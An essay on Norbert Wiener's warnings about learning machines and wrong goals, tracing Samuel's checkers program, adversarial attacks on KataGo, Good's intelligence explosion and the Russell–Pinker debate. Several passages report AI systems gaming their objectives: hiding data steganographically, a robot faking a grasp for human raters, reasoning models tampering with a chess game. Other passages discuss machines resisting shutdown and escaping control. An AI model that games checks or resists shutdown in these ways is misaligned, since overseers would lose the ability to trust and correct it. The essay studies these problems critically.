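A machine may outplay its maker, surprise him, or leave him unable to intervene, and any of these can happen without the others. A calculator does arithmetic better than a man who understands completely how it works. A program may make a move that surprises its programmer and then lose the game. A driver whose brakes have failed on a hill cannot stop his car, though he may know exactly where it is going.

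Samuel's program outplayed and surprised him, but he could still intervene. Wiener does not distinguish being outplayed or surprised by a program from being unable to intervene. Because checkers programs can learn to beat their programmers, he infers that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is true if completely effective control means deciding every move. But Samuel gave up that kind of control on purpose when he wrote a program to choose its own moves, and he would have lacked it even if he had won every game. If completely effective control means being able to see what the program is doing and to change or stop it in time, losing at checkers does not show that Samuel lacked it.

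The distinction was available before either man wrote. In February 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* observed that a chess machine might defeat its designer, who could then easily weaken its play if annoyed enough.

Samuel had several ways to monitor and control his program. It frequently listed its 12 leading features and their correlations, so he could follow what it was learning. He could suspend learning while he tested it, or return it to an earlier condition if learning went wrong. He could also change the stored limits on how far it looked ahead, by hand and at any time. Even when he lost to the program, he kept all his power over it as its programmer, like the chess master who could have overturned the board. He could therefore let it beat him without risking anything beyond the game.

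Samuel could have reset the program whether he was winning or losing. Accounts differ on how often it beat him. Burck wrote in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him", while Wiener says that Samuel had recovered and could win again. They may be describing different periods, since Samuel went on improving the program.

His control was not perfect, however. He could correct the programming error in his second test series, but it still affected some of the games. This is a small example of what Wiener meant by ataxia, though the error only spoiled some data.

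Samuel was therefore right to deny that his defeat showed a loss of control, but his main reason, that the machine has no will, was poor. A machine without a will can still do harm before anyone understands what it is doing. Samuel's points about will and about what the programmer puts in are relevant to Wiener's comparison with slaves and Wiener's claims about originality. They do not answer Wiener's argument about time, which Samuel's own explanation of why the program won tends to support. Wiener was wrong to use checkers as an example of a machine escaping control. His warning applies to machines whose actions are fast, hard to undo, and have effects outside the game.

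### Neural networks in chess and Go

Samuel allowed one apparent exception to his view. According to Burck, he acknowledged that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

In 1959 Samuel described two ways to make a machine learn. One was to train a randomly connected network, something like a nervous system, by reward and punishment. The other was to build a highly organised program that could learn only certain things. He expected the network approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he chose the organised program because the networks of his day were far too small to be practical.

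Modern chess and Go programs rely heavily on neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, using a network to evaluate positions instead of a handwritten list of features. Its makers knew how they had trained it, but they could not tell from this what it had learned about chess.

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished one plan from another. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few players this is only modest evidence, but it fits Wiener's view that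 people may come to understand a machine's methods long after it has used them to win. It also gives some support to Samuel, since people could learn at least part of what the machine had discovered.

Go provides a better test of Wiener's premise that anyone who foresees a machine's habits can beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, largely by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which it failed to defend until it was too late. Human experts, though far slower than KataGo, learned to exploit this habit and beat it without help from a computer.

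Removing the habit was much harder. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against such attacks and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

Samuel could change a number by hand or go back to an earlier version of his program. KataGo's developers can do the same, and anyone can stop it mid-game. But even someone who knows about a particular fault in a neural network may have no reliable way to correct it without switching the program off. Someone also has to find the fault first, and people have little reason to look for one while the machine is winning.

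## From winning the game to pursuing the wrong goal

KataGo lost because of a hidden fault. Wiener worried more about machines that win, because a machine can do exactly what its makers asked and still ruin them.

Wiener's definition of learning connects checkers to this danger. In his account, a machine learns if it changes how it acts in order to do better by some criterion of merit. In checkers the criterion is winning under the rules, and players can tell whether somebody has won even when they are very unsure how to win. A machine could learn any other activity in the same way if someone supplied an equally clear test.

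### Activities without a clear test

War and business resemble games, and Wiener expected people to formalize them until machines could play them. He suspected that military planners were already doing this to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. But business has no stable test of success. For example, a steel production figure means something different whenever steelmaking changes or a rival material appears. Wiener compared the economic game to the Queen of Hearts' croquet in *Alice in Wonderland* because he thought its rules changed about every ten years.

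Translation has a different problem, which is that only people can judge whether a translation is good, meaning that it gives its readers the same impression the original gave to its own readers. Wiener suggests a partial test, in which one machine translates English into Danish and a second, independent machine translates the Danish back. Someone who knows English then checks whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original.

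He calls this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that learned together to score well on it could get perfect marks by leaving the English unchanged. Casey Chu and colleagues found something similar in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). They trained neural networks to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The networks learned to hide details of the photograph in the map, using a pattern too faint for people to notice, and then used those details to reconstruct the photograph.

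### Literal-mindedness

Wiener calls this literal-mindedness, an idea he takes from old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200, and receives it as compensation when factory machinery kills his son. The magic grants his wish as he worded it, without regard to what he meant. Wiener expected learning machines to behave the same way. If you set a machine to win, it will ignore anything the definition of victory leaves out.

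Wiener had this idea years before Samuel's program could learn. The newsletter Pessimists Archive quotes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the editor rejected. In it, he predicts that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

His main example is a war game. Suppose a machine must choose between two plans. Under plan A, the enemy loses 60 per cent of its country and the machine's side loses 10 per cent of its own. Under plan B, the enemy loses 70 per cent and the machine's side loses everything. If the game scores only the enemy's losses, the machine will choose B. Wiener says the definition of victory must therefore include survival.

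Survival must also have enough weight. If the score is the enemy's losses minus *w* times one's own, plan A scores 60 − 10*w* and plan B scores 70 − 100*w*. The machine still chooses B whenever *w* is less than one ninth, so a designer who included survival but gave it a weight of one tenth would still lose his country.

Nobody could learn the right weights for nuclear war from experience. Wiener points out in his 1960 essay that acquiring enough experience would probably wipe out humanity, so the machine would have to learn from a game. The rules of that game would rest on guesses about hunger, disease and demoralization. In *God and Golem* he adds that the guesses would probably be biased, because the people who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots.

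The essay also has a commercial example, which Wiener left out of the book. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner. The owner could have stopped production at any time, but he had given the factory the wrong goal and did not realize until the warehouse was full that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener brings the two problems together in the essay's most famous sentence. He says that before we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want, rather than something that only resembles it. People who quote only the second half leave out the condition that we cannot interfere. That condition matters because a wrong goal is much less dangerous when somebody can see its effects and change it in time. Samuel ran little risk because he set the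 value of piece advantage himself and could change it whenever he liked.

### The slave who never objects

Wiener's claim that complete intelligence and complete subservience conflict works better as a point about goals than as a prediction of revolt. A slave who does only what his master says needs orders that cover every case. If the master wants him to handle cases the orders leave out, the slave must judge what the master would have wanted. The clever Greek slave of a Roman owner would then be making some of his owner's decisions. This conflict arises even if the slave has no wishes of his own.

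In *God and Golem*, Wiener is more interested in the faults of the master. He describes the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with people because they are unpredictable and surrounds himself with meek subordinates. Machines delight him because they obey even a wicked order without a questioning glance. Wiener also suspects him of wanting to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions, as the members of a firing squad do when some of them have blank cartridges.

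A subordinate who objects may save his master from a mistake. Someone who replaces the subordinate with a machine must foresee the mistake himself, so Wiener rejects the hope that machines will relieve us of difficult thinking. People ordinarily look a little way ahead and deal with new difficulties as they arise, but the designer of an automatic system has to anticipate every step.

### Wiener's remedies

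The simplest remedy is to make the feedback pass through a person. People usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. This remedy works only if the person notices the problem in time to act, and Wiener's own argument about speed shows that people will not always be able to.

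Wiener wanted a human critic to judge a machine's output where no formal test exists. An expert translator could teach a translating machine by exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils, until it needed only an occasional refresher course. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. Wiener thought a critic was at least as important in medicine, because a machine that diagnosed patients without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

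But the critic has to know good results from bad ones, and Wiener says there are no experts in atomic warfare. A machine may also learn to satisfy the critic without doing the job. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI describes a simulated robot that learned from people's judgements of its behavior. It was supposed to grasp objects, but it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

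Wiener had least faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, an engineer may design a pump to empty itself rather than explode if it breaks down. This helps against a danger the engineer already understands, but not against one that nobody has recognized. Wiener was thinking of dangers to the whole human race, which might become obvious only when it was too late. He thought failsafe devices might be necessary but could not be enough.

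### Butler, Turing and Good

Nearly a century before Wiener's essay, Samuel Butler imagined machines taking over. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, he argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to man took the place of natural selection in their evolution. He predicted that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The machines would treat him kindly because they would need him to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

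Butler ended his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. He was writing satire, but the dependence he describes does not require a machine to be hostile, or even intelligent. It also does not require anyone to give a machine a mistaken order, so the letter has no equivalent of Wiener's wrong goal.

Alan Turing discussed the danger in two talks in 1951, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. In one, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he said that even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other, he said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their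 wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

It is not clear how seriously Turing meant this. A 2018 Oxford University Press blog article treats the remarks as satire. It takes his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that he was being ironic when he said that pigs or rats might also supersede us, but the two remarks come from different talks. Gonçalves argues that Turing was mocking intellectuals who feared for their position, but did believe such machines were possible. This fits the texts better, since people can joke about things they expect to happen.

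The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, explained how machines might come to surpass us by so much. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper of 1959. Good wrote there that a good enough machine could design an even better one, leading to an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

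1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good said the first such machine would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Gizmodo points out that people who quote this often omit the proviso. They also omit the paper's opening claim that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1970 Good explained that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

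Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), which Muehlhauser's timeline includes, described the danger of a badly chosen goal before Wiener did. In the story, robots built to serve men and guard them from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomize those who resist. Wiener connected the danger to a working example, Samuel's program, which learned to beat its maker by pursuing a goal that its maker had chosen. He also traced the danger to the goal itself, so a machine need not be superhuman to be dangerous. His warning therefore applies much earlier than Good's.

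Wiener did not have Good's idea of a machine that improves itself by design. His closest idea was of machines that reproduce. He proposed to copy an unknown device by feeding the same random electrical noise into it and into a set of standard devices. He would then multiply its output by that of each standard device and average over time to find how much of each standard device to include in the copy. Errors in copying would pass to later copies, which would allow a kind of natural selection. But the variations would be accidental, and none of the machines would design a better one.

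Wiener also did not explain how a machine might acquire aims of its own, including the aim of staying in control. He relies on the comparison with slaves to argue that more capable machines bring Butler's catastrophe nearer, but that comparison cannot support such a sweeping conclusion.

### The press in 1964

Magazines in 1964 were mostly interested in whether machines would get the better of man. That February, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether thinking machines might take over. He replied that if man was not smarter than the machine, it would be just too bad, but that this would be suicide by man, not assassination by the machine. He called talk of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". When the interviewer asked about military decisions, Wiener brought up the problem of goals, warning that a computer with the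 wrong criterion could win a war "technically" and destroy everything. He said machines should tell us what would happen if we pushed the button, and especially when not to push it.

The magazine also asked Robert Fano of MIT whether people should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano said this would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow.

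Burck's October *Fortune* article discussed the fear that computers would outwit man but did not mention Wiener. Samuel was more willing than Wiener to predict that machines would design more powerful machines, but he insisted that people would first have to show them how, and so would stay in control. The psychologist Ulric Neisser came closer to Wiener's argument when he said that a person's activity serves many motives at once, whereas a computer is single-minded. This single-mindedness does no harm in technical work, where the criteria of success are fairly simple, but it matters a great deal in social, military or moral decisions.

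Burck also discussed an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who warned that a computer might choose a highway's route from physical factors alone and overlook how ugly the result would be. He called their warnings one-sided, but thought they would give pause to anyone but a fool. He trusted competition to discipline any company that left its judgement to machines. That is reasonable where a company suffers from its own mistakes, but the people who have to live beside an ugly highway usually didn't plan it.

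### Russell and Pinker

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done the most to revive Wiener's argument. He took the title of his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" (2019) from Wiener's 1960 sentence, which he also quotes in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell thinks AI researchers went wrong by building machines to pursue fixed objectives, since people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behavior.

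*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, explains why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and he knows what he wants, he will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The expected value is then 6, so the machine does best by leaving the decision to him.

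The advantage depends on the machine's uncertainty and on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the expected value of asking him falls to 6 − 10*e*, and the machine does better to act at once when *e* is above 0.4. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey replied to Russell's approach with examples in which a machine ignores a shutdown instruction because its designers made a mistake in its model of what people want. Designers who use Russell's approach must still specify correctly how the machine should learn the goal, even though they no longer have to specify the goal completely.

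In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with foreseeing the problem of wrong goals but calls the usual disaster scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they depend on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and on the machine being brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. Pinker says that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, rather than extra features an engineer might forget to add.

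Nick Bostrom had already answered the point about understanding in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine may understand that its makers meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it. Pinker's own essay supports this reply, because he says earlier that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could know what we want without wanting to do it.

Pinker uses the same distinction to argue that intelligent machines would have no reason to seek power, since human ambition comes from natural selection. Russell's usual reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its makers never gave it an instinct for survival. This fills part of a gap in Wiener's argument about subservience, though how strongly a real machine will act on such a reason depends on how its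 makers build and train it.

Pinker's best argument is that, in practice, engineers test machines for safety and keep adjusting them. He notes that rates of accidental death in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, and he presents this as an example of the social feedback that Wiener recommended. This is good evidence about accidents that happen often enough for people to learn from them, but Wiener's main example was nuclear war, where people might not get a second chance.

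### Machines that cheat

Palisade Research found in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025) that some AI models, when told to beat a strong chess engine, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay it. In terms of Wiener's puzzle, these models did not win a significant game, because they used a power outside the game, as a chess master would if he overturned the board.

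Such models can explain in plain English what it means to play fairly, so they probably didn't act as they did because they misunderstood the task. That counts against Pinker's claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not make such mistakes.

A chess experiment cannot show how often models cheat in ordinary work, but even a low rate would matter. If a model cheated on one task in 200, a company that gave it 10,000 tasks could expect it to cheat on about 50, and would need a way to find out which.
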